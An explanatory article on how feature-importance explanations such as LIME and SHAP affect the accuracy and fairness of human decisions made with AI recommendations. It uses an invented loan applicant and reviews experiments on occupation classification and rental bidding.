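# Feature-importance explanations and the fairness of human decisions made with AI advice

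## Feature attributions, overrides and measures of fairness

Lenders, employers and courts use AI systems that recommend a decision and leave the final say to a person. A lender's software might mark an application as risky, and a loan officer then follows the mark or overrides it. Many of these systems are hard to interpret, so developers often attach an explanation to the recommendation. One popular kind is the *feature attribution*, or feature-importance explanation, which gives each input feature a signed number for how far it pushed one prediction up or down. Its supporters hope that it will also guard against discrimination, because an officer who sees that the software marked an applicant down for being a woman can override the recommendation. Experiments can test whether people who see such explanations make fairer decisions. A single loan application is enough to introduce the methods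 and measures these experiments use.

### From an application to a recommendation

Ana, an invented applicant, asks an online lender for 15,000 dollars. She works full time as a nurse and wants the money to pay off other debts. The lender's model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability, here the probability that the applicant repays on time. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, used models of this type in an experiment with records from the lending site Prosper. US law bars lenders from considering gender, so the records did not contain it, and the researchers added an artificial gender feature in order to produce a biased model. Ana's lender has a similar one, with these made-up weights:

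| Feature | Ana's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount, in standard deviations above the average | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.60 |
| Full-time job | 1 | +0.5 | +0.50 |
| Health-care occupation | 1 | +0.3 | +0.30 |
| Loan pays off other debt | 1 | +0.1 | +0.10 |
| Woman | 1 | −0.9 | −0.90 |

The contributions add up to −0.60. The model also has a constant of +0.20, which brings Ana's score to −0.40. The logistic function converts the score into a probability:

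$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.40}} \approx 0.40$$

The lender's threshold is 50%, so the system recommends turning Ana down. A man with the same job, debts and request would score +0.50, a probability of 62%, and the system would recommend approval.

The last column of the table is a feature attribution. Goyal and colleagues computed theirs in nearly the same way and drew the numbers as bars, blue for a push towards "complete" and red for a push towards "late". The column describes the model's arithmetic completely but holds no information about whether Ana will repay, so an officer needs another source for that.

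### LIME and SHAP

Many models are not simple sums, so they have no column of weights to read off. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which instead fits a simple model around one case. For Ana, the program would generate a few thousand altered copies of her application, each with some features changed or switched off, and run the lender's model on every copy. It would then give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original and fit a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. With text, switching a feature off means deleting a word. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the original model is highly non-linear even in the immediate neighbourhood of a case, no linear model will describe it faithfully there.

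SHAP divides up the prediction by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which economists devised for sharing a team's winnings among its members. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set it out, the calculation starts from the model's average output, reveals Ana's features one at a time and records how far the expected output moves at each step. The order can matter. Suppose a model subtracts one point only from people who both want a large loan and lack a steady job, and suppose a fact not yet revealed counts as absent. Whichever fact comes second then takes the blame for the whole point, and the other takes none. SHAP averages over every possible order, so each fact ends up with half a point. In symbols, feature *i* receives

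$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is a set of features revealed before *i*, and *f(S)* is the model's expected output once the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. Five features have 120 possible orderings. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive attribution has all three properties they wanted. One of these is that the attributions sum to the model's actual output, which LIME can violate with its usual settings.

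For a linear model with independent features, the order in which features are added doesn't matter, and a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between Ana's value and the average value. (These values must be added to the average output. The paper's linear formula uses the model's constant instead, which gives the wrong total.) If half of all applicants are women, Ana's gender gets −0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = −0.45, half the figure in the table. Her loan amount keeps its −0.60, because a normalised feature averages zero. Gender therefore has the longest bar when the display shows weight times value, but the loan amount has the longest when it shows SHAP values, even though the model, applicant and recommendation are the same. For a male applicant, weight times value gives gender a zero, while SHAP gives it +0.45. Both calculations are correct, but an officer looking for signs of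 gender bias could easily form different impressions from them.

Attributions for text are usually shown as coloured words. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) used LIME to colour words in short biographies for an occupation-guessing task. Blue words pushed the prediction towards "professor" and orange words towards "teacher", with deeper shades for stronger effects.

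### Following and overriding

The officer who handles Ana's file is what researchers call a *human in the loop*, a person with the power to override the system's recommendation. *Adherence* means following the recommendation and *override* means deciding against it. Since the recommendation itself may be right or wrong, there are four possible results:

| | Person follows | Person decides against |
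|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| Recommendation wrong | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

If Ana would repay, the advice to turn her down is wrong, and an officer who approves her makes a corrective override. If she would default, the same approval is a detrimental override, but the two can't be told apart when the officer makes the decision.

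A final decision is correct in two of the four cells, so the accuracy of the final decisions is the share of correct adherence plus the share of corrective overrides. The accuracy of the AI alone is correct adherence plus detrimental overrides, because in both of those cells the recommendation was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, wrote down both equations. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple test of whether the person adds anything:

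final accuracy − AI accuracy = corrective overrides − detrimental overrides

Say that three officers each handle 100 applications, and that the system is right about 70 of them.

| Officer | Corrective overrides | Detrimental overrides | All overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 20 | 70% |
| Carla | 20 | 20 | 40 | 70% |
| Deniz | 20 | 10 | 30 | 80% |

Carla overrides twice as often as Ben and is no more accurate. Deniz overrides less often than Carla and does better than the system alone, because more of Deniz's overrides fall on wrong recommendations. An officer who overrode at random would lose a net four correct decisions for every ten overrides, because on average seven would fall on correct recommendations and three on wrong ones. An explanation that makes people override more often therefore improves accuracy only if it leads them to override the wrong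 recommendations in particular.

Researchers now often report how often people follow right advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice, which helps show whether people can tell the two apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) studied advice with natural-language explanations and found that adding the explanations raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and rejecting wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was right, adherence rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. But the effect of explanations on adherence did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so there is little sign that people became better at distinguishing them.

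The four cells leave out what the person would have decided alone. An officer who had already decided to turn Ana down before seeing the advice counts as adhering to it, although it changed nothing. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 dealt with this by asking for a decision before the advice and another after it. This design can identify people who started wrong and switched to correct advice, and those who started right and resisted bad advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues preferred to show the advice from the start, arguing that many real decisions involve no separate human judgement beforehand and that people who have committed to a first answer may cling to it.

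### Measures of fairness

*Distributive fairness* concerns the outcomes that different groups receive, which here are the final human decisions. Two measures recur in the experiments. *Error-rate disparity* is the difference between two groups in how often people of the same true class are misjudged, and researchers compute it separately for each class. The *parity ratio* is the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate divided by the advantaged group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

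The example has 100 women and 100 men, and exactly half of each group would repay. The middle columns show the decisions when the officer follows every recommendation. In the last column, the officer has approved 20 more women, ten of whom would repay.

| | Men | Women | Women after 20 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, turned down | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Would default, approved | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
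| Approved in all | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Before the overrides, the lender turns away 40% of the women who would repay and 20% of the men who would, an error-rate disparity of 20 percentage points. Among those who would default, the disparity is also 20 points, in the other direction. The parity ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. After the overrides, both disparities are zero and the parity ratio is 1. The lender still makes 60 errors in 200 decisions, the same number as before, because ten of the overrides were corrective and ten were detrimental. This is an *error shift*, a change in who bears the errors or in which kind of error is made, without a reduction in the total. Someone who cares only about equal treatment of the groups may be content with an error shift, but it differs from spotting the system's mistakes, and one cannot tell the two apart from a fairness score alone.

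The measures can also conflict. If 40% of the women in the pool repaid and 60% of the men did, an officer who judged every applicant correctly would have no error-rate disparity but a parity ratio of 0.67. Goyal and colleagues built their data with these proportions to imitate records shaped by past bias. Anyone who chooses the parity ratio in such a case implicitly assumes that the recorded outcomes cannot be fully trusted.

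A common threshold for the parity ratio is the *four-fifths rule*, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Ana's lender falls below this threshold. The rule comes from US hiring guidance, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and its legal standing has weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) held that the guidelines relied on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment discrimination statute. In December the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The commission had earlier said that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines, the National Law Review reported. These legal changes don't affect the ratio's use as a measure in experiments.

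*Procedural fairness* concerns how a decision is made, such as which facts went into it and whether the same rules applied to everyone. Feature attributions bear on this directly because they list what went into a prediction, but they do not show acceptance rates or error rates for groups. An officer who sees a red bar beside "woman" on Ana's file learns something about procedure but has to guess at those rates.

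*Fairness perception* is how fair a person says the system is. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl measured it by asking participants how much they agreed with three statements, such as that the AI's procedures were free of bias. This rating can fall while the decisions stay the same or get worse, so it cannot replace a count of who got the loan.

### Fairness through unawareness

Ana's lender could delete the gender feature, following the idea researchers call *fairness through unawareness*, that a system is fair if it makes no use of information about a person's group. Deleting the feature does not guarantee fair outcomes, because other features may carry the same information. If Ana's application names a women's college, a retrained model can attach the negative weight to the college, which has become a proxy feature, and still recommend turning her down. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl cite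 earlier work on a classifier that predicted people's occupations from their biographies. Its errors still differed between women and men when it no longer used pronouns and other explicit signs of gender.

Fair outcomes do not require removing protected features from a model. For example, women with short credit histories might repay more reliably than men with equally short ones. A model without gender as an input would give both groups the same middling score, which would be too low for the women. Including gender would correct the mistake. In some real cases, including a protected feature has left women or Black people better off. In studies that Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl review, people also changed their minds about using such features when they learned that doing so made a model more accurate or evened out its error rates.

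This makes an attribution harder for an officer to interpret. A bar for gender shows that the model used gender, which may be unlawful whatever the result, but not that women fare worse than they would if the model ignored it. The absence of such a bar gives little reassurance, because the model may be using college, listed further down, as a proxy for gender.

### The claim that explanations help people correct unfair advice

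Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, hoped that people would use explanations to catch bad models. They showed a text classifier with 94% accuracy on held-out data that sorted documents about atheism and Christianity by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. Anyone who sees those words highlighted can tell that something is wrong. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) expressed an early version of the same hope for fairness in *Explaining Models*, where they wrote that explanations offer the human in the loop a more effective interface, "enabling people to identify and address fairness and other issues".

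Their own experiment tested the first of those verbs. They trained a logistic regression on criminal records from Florida to predict reoffending, and recruited 160 online workers, who each judged six cases with one of four styles of explanation. For each case, the workers made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and explanation, and then rated the software's fairness on a seven-point scale. In some cases, changing only the defendant's race would have flipped the prediction, just as changing only Ana's gender flips hers. The workers rated the software as less fair in those cases. An explanation that stated the flip exposed the problem best, but only to people who already thought using race was unfair. A general list of how strongly each feature counted, the style closest to a feature attribution, did less to distinguish the affected cases.

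Nobody in the study made a final decision after seeing the explanation, so it could not show whether people would address the problems they had identified. To do that, an officer has to notice the problem on the screen, take it as a reason to distrust that particular recommendation, and then override the wrong recommendations while leaving the right ones alone. The last step looks the most doubtful, since Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance. Their review does not settle whether explanations make decisions fairer, however, because a shift in errors can make the treatment of two groups more equal even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

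## How highlighted features change which recommendations people override

An officer's reaction to an attribution may depend on which features it marks as important. The officer may distrust a recommendation if "woman" has the longest bar on Ana's file, but accept the same recommendation without question if the loan amount does. Schoeffer and colleagues tested this idea on final decisions, which Dodge and colleagues had not collected. They held the AI's recommendations constant and varied only which words they highlighted. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more recommendations than those who saw job-related words highlighted, and they treated men and women more equally, but they were no better at identifying wrong recommendations.

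### One set of recommendations, two sets of highlights

The task comes from recruiting, where companies that look for candidates online often have to infer a person's occupation from a text. A professor whom the software mistakes for a teacher may never see the right job advert. The researchers recruited 600 lay people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each participant read 14 short biographies, with an AI recommendation beside each one, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned equal numbers of participants to see no highlights, task-relevant highlights or gendered highlights. Participants earned about £10.58 an hour plus five pence for each correct answer, which gave them a small incentive to be accurate but no incentive to be fair.

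The biographies came from a public collection of about 400,000, which lists each person's occupation, with gender inferred from "she" or "he". In the collection, 55% of the professors are men and 60% of the teachers are women. The researchers trained two logistic regressions on equal numbers of professors and teachers. The task-relevant model could use 543 words that are more common in biographies of professors or teachers than in those of any other occupation, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The gendered model could use only the 214 words that best predict a person's gender. These include pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also proxies such as "dance" and "engineering". The researchers then used LIME to colour the words that most influenced each model's predictions. For the same biography, one participant might see "research" and "students" in colour while another saw "she".

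The comparison only works if the two models agree. From 16,221 biographies that neither model had trained on, the researchers kept those of 50 to 100 words for which both models gave the same answer with similar confidence, and for which neither was more than 80% sure. That left 690, which they narrowed down by hand to 14:

| Person | True occupation | AI recommendation | AI right? | Biographies |
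|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Teacher | Teacher | Yes | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Teacher | No | 3 |
| Woman | Professor | Professor | Yes | 1 |
| Man | Teacher | Teacher | Yes | 1 |
| Man | Teacher | Professor | No | 3 |
| Man | Professor | Professor | Yes | 3 |

For 12 of the 14 biographies, the AI's recommendation follows the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers. The other two kept participants from concluding that the AI always did so, and every participant saw both among the first five biographies. The researchers left out errors in the opposite direction, such as mistaking a male professor for a teacher, because a biased model makes them less often. The published percentages add up only for the 12 stereotype-aligned biographies, so the figures below cover only those. The AI is right on half of them.

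### More overrides without more accuracy

| Share of decisions | No highlights | Task-relevant | Gendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| All overrides | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Corrective overrides | 25.0% | 23.0% | 25.7% |
| Detrimental overrides | 15.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |

Schoeffer and colleagues called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one of that size or larger less than 5% of the time (*p* below 0.05). They called results with *p* between 0.05 and 0.10 "marginally significant" and noted that these are weaker evidence. The three accuracy figures do not differ significantly overall (*p* = 0.260), or for the men's or women's biographies separately.

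Participants in the gendered arm overrode 4.5 percentage points more of the AI's recommendations than those in the task-relevant arm, a significant difference (*p* = 0.005). *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023), a dissertation that includes the same experiment, also compares both arms with the unexplained arm. Overrides rose with gendered highlights, but the difference was marginal (*p* = 0.082), and they fell with task-relevant highlights, but not significantly (*p* = 0.307). The evidence that the two kinds of highlight have different effects is therefore stronger than the evidence that either has a different effect from showing no highlights.

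The extra overrides in the gendered arm were mostly detrimental. Detrimental overrides rose significantly, from 15.5% to 17.8% of decisions (*p* = 0.012), while corrective overrides hardly changed (*p* = 0.485). In the task-relevant arm, corrective overrides fell by two percentage points, a marginal result (*p* = 0.097), and detrimental overrides did not change significantly.

Participants who saw no explanations could partly tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They overrode about 50% of the wrong recommendations and 31% of the right ones, a gap of 19 points. The gap was about 14 points with task-relevant highlights (46% against 32%) and 16 points with gendered ones (52% against 36%). Because the AI was right half the time, final accuracy equals 50% plus half of this gap, so the accuracy test also tests whether participants' discernment changed. It detected no change, though estimated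 discernment was slightly worse with either kind of highlight.

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary for the University of Texas, Gallaga quotes De-Arteaga as saying that the explanations do not "lead humans to make better quality decisions or fairer decisions". The accuracy figures support the claim about quality. Whether the claim about fairness holds depends on how fairness is defined, because error-rate disparity did change.

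### Who bore the errors

Schoeffer and colleagues assumed that "professor" is the higher-status label. They called it a promotion when a participant took a teacher for a professor, and a demotion when a participant took a professor for a teacher. In Ana's world, a promotion corresponds to approving someone who will default and a demotion to turning away someone who would repay. The *p*-values in this table compare each error rate with the rate in the unexplained arm:

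| Error | No highlights | Task-relevant | Gendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men teachers promoted | 58.9% | 67.0% (*p* = 0.011) | 60.4% (*p* = 0.588) |
| Women teachers promoted | 39.9% | 47.1% (*p* = 0.013) | 44.2% (*p* = 0.110) |
| **Disparity in promotions** | **19.0 points** | **19.9 points** | **16.2 points** |
| Women professors demoted | 41.3% | 41.1% (*p* = 0.834) | 36.6% (*p* = 0.083) |
| Men professors demoted | 21.9% | 17.0% (*p* = 0.047) | 26.9% (*p* = 0.078) |
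| **Disparity in demotions** | **19.3 points** | **24.1 points** | **9.7 points** |

The researchers selected the cases so that anyone who followed all twelve recommendations would demote every woman professor to "teacher" and no man, a disparity of 100 points. Even without highlights, participants reduced the disparity to about 19 points, partly because people in every arm overrode "teacher" more readily than "professor". The two exceptional biographies suggest that this had more to do with the label than with gender, since participants overrode the correct "teacher" for a man more often than the correct "professor" for a woman.

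Gendered highlights halved the disparity in demotions, from 19.3 to 9.7 points. Participants demoted women professors 4.7 points less often and men professors 5.0 points more often, so about half of the improvement came from misjudging more men. Both changes are only marginally significant. The disparity in promotions fell by less, and neither of the two changes behind that drop is significant.

With task-relevant highlights, the disparity in demotions rose to 24.1 points, while the disparity in promotions barely changed. Participants promoted significantly more men teachers and women teachers and demoted significantly fewer men professors, but they demoted women professors as often as before. Schoeffer and colleagues concluded that these highlights led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotypes. That fits the results for men's biographies well, but promoting more women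 teachers runs against the stereotype. The highlights may simply have made people more willing to answer "professor" for everyone except women professors.

The share of people whom participants called professors, which one can work out from the published error rates, supports this second reading:

| Called professor | No highlights | Task-relevant | Gendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.5% | 75.0% | 66.8% |
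| Women | 49.3% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Parity ratio | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Women fared about equally well with either kind of highlight. The two groups shown highlights differed mainly in how they treated the men, whom participants called professors much more often when the highlights looked relevant to the job.

Schoeffer and colleagues tested the separate error rates but not the disparities themselves, and the dissertation's list of pairwise tests doesn't include the disparities either. The fall from 19.3 to 9.7 points therefore combines two marginally significant changes and was not itself tested. Both changes narrow the disparity, so a direct test might have given a firmer result than either alone. The study also compared override rates with those in the unexplained arm in 14 distinct tests, of which four were significant and another four marginal. Chance alone would produce fewer than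 one significant result on average, so the highlights very probably did change people's behaviour. However, none of the four would survive a strict correction for the number of tests, and three of them belong to the task-relevant arm. The evidence that job-related highlights changed who bore the errors is somewhat firmer than the evidence that gendered highlights helped women.

### Why disparities can change while accuracy stands still

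Schoeffer and colleagues attributed the smaller disparities to a shift in errors. A short calculation, not theirs but based on their definitions and published rates, shows how such a shift can leave accuracy unchanged.

Take one class of recommendations, such as all the women whom the AI labels as teachers, and let *e* be the share of these recommendations that are wrong. Suppose that an explanation raises the override rate among the wrong recommendations by *c* and the override rate among the right ones by *r*. Accuracy changes by the extra corrective overrides minus the extra detrimental ones, so

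$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = e\,c - (1-e)\,r$$

If the explanation makes people more suspicious without helping them choose, both rates rise by the same amount *d*, and the formula becomes

$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = e\,d - (1-e)\,d = d\,(2e-1)$$

When *e* is 0.5, this is zero for any *d*. In the experiment, the AI was wrong about three of the six women it labelled as teachers and three of the six men it labelled as professors. Overriding these stereotype-aligned recommendations indiscriminately therefore did not reduce accuracy on average.

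The women's biographies in the gendered arm come close to this pure case. Participants overrode 4.7 percentage points more of the wrong recommendations than in the unexplained arm and 4.3 points more of the right ones, and accuracy went from 59.4% to 59.6%. For men's biographies, participants overrode 5.0 points more of the right recommendations and 1.5 points fewer of the wrong ones. Accuracy fell from 59.6% to 56.4%, a drop within the range of chance.

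The disparities behave differently. A woman professor in this set escapes demotion only if the participant overrides the AI, and a man professor suffers demotion only if the participant overrides it. Hence

disparity in demotions = 100 − overrides of wrong advice about women − overrides of right advice about men

with each term in percent. Overrides of either kind make the disparity smaller, whether or not the person had a good reason for them. If both rates rise by *d*, the disparity falls by 2*d* until it reaches zero. In the gendered arm the two increases were 4.7 and 5.0 points, which add up to the observed fall, give or take rounding.

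Suppose a participant ignores the biographies and tosses a coin to decide whether to follow each recommendation. On average, this person misjudges half the men and half the women in both occupations, so both disparities disappear. Their accuracy is 50%, the same as the AI's and almost ten points below that of participants who read the biographies without highlights. Yet on error-rate disparity alone, the coin-tosser would rank above all three groups of real participants.

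### The cost when the AI is usually right

Few organisations would use a tool that is wrong half the time, so overriding recommendations without regard to whether they are right will usually lower accuracy. Suppose that Ana's lender recommends turning down 100 women, 20 of whom would in fact repay, so that *e* is 0.2. Gender bars on the screen lead the officers to override an extra 10% of these recommendations indiscriminately. The officers approve ten more women, two who will repay and eight who will default. This corrects two errors and adds eight, so accuracy among these women falls by six percentage points.

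The parity ratio would rise all the same, because it counts approvals only.

The next table shows how much accuracy falls, at several error shares, when overrides rise indiscriminately by ten points. The last column shows how selective the extra overrides must be to leave accuracy unchanged.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Change in accuracy | Rise on wrong advice needed for each point of rise on right advice |
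|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 1 point |
| 40% | −2 points | 1.5 points |
| 20% | −6 points | 4 points |
| 10% | −8 points | 9 points |

The models in the experiment performed much better than the selected biographies suggest. On held-out texts, half by professors and half by teachers, the task-relevant model had an F1 score of 0.87 and the gendered model 0.77. (F1 combines the share of relevant cases that a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct; the maximum is 1.) These scores rule out an error rate near 50% on such texts. The share of errors was high because of how the researchers selected the biographies, which made sense because the experiment needed enough wrong recommendations to study.

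If participants had changed their override rates by the same amounts in a setting where *e* was 0.2, gendered highlights would have lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on the women labelled as teachers and by 4.3 points on the men labelled as professors. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because people might override a better AI less often. Schöffer's dissertation contains a related result. If people cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and the AI does better than chance, expected accuracy rises linearly with adherence. Schöffer also shows that when an AI is 90% accurate, anyone who follows less than 80% of its recommendations cannot do better than the AI alone, however well they choose which ones to override. For an AI that is 80% accurate, the threshold is 60%, which is about how often participants in this experiment followed the AI.

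The calculation also shows that distrust can improve decisions if the error rate is high enough among the recommendations people come to distrust. That rate can be far higher than the system's overall error rate. If a biased lender's software were wrong about 60% of the women it marked for refusal, officers who overrode those refusals at random would improve both accuracy and equality. Officers can't learn from a bar for gender whether the refusals are wrong that often. Someone would have to measure *e* for each group and each type of recommendation in a deployed system to know whether more overriding is desirable.

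### Fairness perception and overriding

People who see gendered words may override more recommendations because they think the system is unfair and stop trusting it. Before running the experiment, the same researchers had proposed a similar process in *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022). They hypothesised that unwarranted impressions of fairness would lead people to follow advice they should reject, and that unwarranted impressions of unfairness would lead them to reject advice they should follow. Earlier studies had mostly examined how explanations affect either perceptions or reliance, not both together.

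Participants in the two explained arms rated the AI's fairness after finishing all 14 decisions, so the questions could not influence their choices. The rating averages three answers on a scale from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fair). It was 3.53 in the task-relevant arm and 2.54 in the gendered arm, a significant difference of about one standard deviation. Both groups received the same recommendations with the same errors, so the advice had the same gender disparity in both arms. The participants were judging the words the model used, as the questions asked them to. One of the three statements was about whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words, so some difference was to be expected. The unexplained arm did not answer these questions, so it is unclear whether gendered highlights lowered the rating, task-relevant ones raised it, or both.

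Fairness ratings were closely associated with overrides. Participants who gave the lowest rating overrode 52% of the recommendations on average, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. The pattern held within each arm, so the difference between the two kinds of highlight does not fully explain it. But corrective and detrimental overrides both became more common as the rating fell, at about the same rate in the gendered arm, so participants who considered the system unfair were no better at judging which recommendations to override.

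This link is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the highlights but not participants' opinions of the AI. Someone who had overridden the AI on seven of 14 biographies might conclude afterwards that it was biased, so the overrides may have come before the opinion. People who generally distrust software might also override more and rate the AI lower, regardless of the highlights. Gallaga writes that participants overrode more "because the humans suspected gender bias", which is plausible, but the study's design can't establish it.

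The size of the effects is at least compatible with the idea that highlights change perceived fairness, which in turn changes overrides. Override rates differ by 21 percentage points between the two ends of the fairness scale, which are four points apart, so each point corresponds to roughly five percentage points. The two groups that saw explanations differed by one point in perceived fairness, so their override rates should differ by about five percentage points if perceptions drove behaviour. The observed difference was 4.5 percentage points. A stronger test would change people's opinion of the system without changing the highlights and then count their overrides.

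Schoeffer and colleagues also tentatively suggested that gendered words might have such an effect because anyone can see at a glance that a model is using "she", while checking whether a recommendation is right takes effort. They found no sign that the highlights made that check easier.

If perceptions do drive overrides, a developer could influence both by controlling what the explanation displays. Earlier research cited in the paper shows that developers can build explanations that hide a model's use of gender or race behind correlated features that look legitimate. People who saw such an explanation would probably rate the system as fairer and, judging by the task-relevant arm, might also override fewer of its stereotyped errors about men. This can happen without the developer intending it, because explanations of a model that relies on proxies will highlight features that look legitimate.

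### How far the results reach

Each participant saw only one kind of highlight. The researchers chose this design because they wanted a rating of the system as a whole, and because people who rate every case separately may adjust their decisions to match their ratings. Real explanations mix both kinds. The table for Ana's application, for example, lists gender beside the loan amount and the full-time job. The experiment did not test whether a single gendered word among ten job-related ones would make people equally suspicious, or whether they would override only the cases in which such a word appeared. Whether people can be selective in this way matters for the claim that explanations help them correct unfair advice. Schoeffer and colleagues expected that even then people would react to the presence of a sensitive feature, which is an unreliable sign that a recommendation is wrong.

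The participants were lay people with a modest incentive of five pence per correct answer. A recruiter who reads academic biographies every week might be better at recognising a professor, which could change the balance between corrective and detrimental overrides in either arm. The researchers checked that participants in the different arms had similar ideas of what separates a professor from a teacher, so confusion about the job titles is unlikely to explain the differences between arms.

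Another limit is that each error rate used to compare men and women comes from only three biographies, which the researchers picked by hand from 38 finalists. With six hundred participants, the estimates for those three texts are fairly precise, but another three might give a different result. A single biography of a woman professor that happened to sound like a schoolteacher's could account for several points of a disparity. The set also has no errors that run against the stereotype, such as the AI wrongly calling a man a teacher. If gendered highlights make people inclined to call men teachers, as the rise in demotions of men professors suggests, people might be slow to notice such errors.

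Schoeffer and colleagues presented their study as an example of how unreliable feature attributions can be for making decisions fairer, and as a template for testing other explanations. They also suggested telling decision-makers directly how fair a system is. They did not claim that the effects would recur in every setting. Participants in the occupation task could read the whole biography and judge the answer for themselves, which many real decisions don't allow. A loan officer, for example, has only a handful of numbers and can't see whether the applicant will repay.

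## How people take over a biased model's weighting of features

An officer who sees that the lender's model subtracts 0.90 points from Ana's score for being a woman may conclude that the model discriminates, and distrust its advice. But the officer may also read the number as a fact about borrowers. The lender fitted the model to past loans, so a large negative weight could mean that women repay less often, and an officer who believes this may mark women down more than before. The explanation would then make decisions less fair, because people would learn from it how much a feature should count. The risk seems greatest where people can't check the answer themselves, as in lending.

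Experiments on rental bids and on investments suggest that people adopt a model's feature weights, although the results differ on whether the effect lasts once the AI is gone. A hiring experiment with another type of explanation found that people's later choices moved away from the AI's bias.

### Bidding for rentals with a biased price model

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, asked online workers to act as travel agents who book one night in New York for a client. In each task, participants saw a listing with 21 features, including the host's race, and the client's budget, which was $200 for one bed and $250 for more. They then submitted a bid without knowing the host's asking price, which came from the real Airbnb listing. A bid below that price failed and earned nothing, while a bid at or above it earned the participant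 half of the difference between the budget and the bid. For example, with a budget of $200 and an asking price of $120, a bid of $120 earns $40 and a bid of $150 earns $25. The researchers paid participants one real dollar for every 200 they earned, on top of a $2 fee. The best strategy is to predict the asking price and bid just above it.

This incentive does not penalise unequal treatment and may even reward it. Black hosts in the data charged an average of $136.50 a night and White hosts $196.80. Part of that gap reflects differences between the properties. Among listings of similar size, room type, neighbourhood and review scores, the averages were $134.60 and $161.80. The matching was rough, because it divided each numerical feature into only two bands, but a bidder who assumed that Black hosts would accept less would have been right on average.

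The AI predicted the asking price with one of two linear regressions. For the low-bias model, the researchers required the distribution of predicted prices to be nearly the same for Black and White hosts. For the high-bias model, they set the permitted difference to its maximum, which imposed no restriction. The high-bias model was therefore an ordinary price model, with no bias deliberately added or removed.

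Half of the participants who had an AI also saw SHAP values as background colours, with red for features that raised the predicted price, blue for those that lowered it and darker shades for stronger effects. In every task, the colours showed that a Black host lowered the high-bias model's predicted price by a relatively large amount, while race hardly affected the low-bias model's prediction. A fifth group had no AI. The researchers excluded participants who failed an attention check or ever bid less than $20, which left 459 of the original 678.

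Each participant completed ten tasks with the AI. Two of these used very similar listings, one with a Black host and one with a White host. After bidding on the first, the participant learned that it was no longer available but that a similar place nearby was. The bid and the AI's prediction for the first listing stayed on the screen. This design isolates the effect of race better than a comparison of unrelated listings, but it also made race very hard to overlook.

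### Explanations made the bids less equal

Wang and colleagues expressed each bid as a share of the budget and subtracted the average for White hosts from the average for Black hosts. A result of −0.05 means the average bid for Black hosts was lower by 5% of the budget, or $10 out of $200. Like the parity ratio, this measure does not account for whether the decisions were accurate.

| Median gap in bids | Matched pair | All ten tasks |
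|---|---|---|
| Low-bias AI | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| High-bias AI | −0.032 | −0.082 |
| AI without explanations | 0 | −0.011 |
| AI with explanations | −0.036 | −0.023 |

The model's bias clearly affected the gap in both columns (*p* < 0.001). On a $200 budget, the median gap across all ten tasks was $16.40 with the high-bias AI and $0.80 with the low-bias AI. Explanations also widened the gap significantly, with the median rising from zero to $7.20 in the matched pair (*p* = 0.032) and from $2.20 to $4.60 across all tasks (*p* = 0.025). People without an AI treated the two groups about equally, and people with one were generally less biased than the model that advised them.

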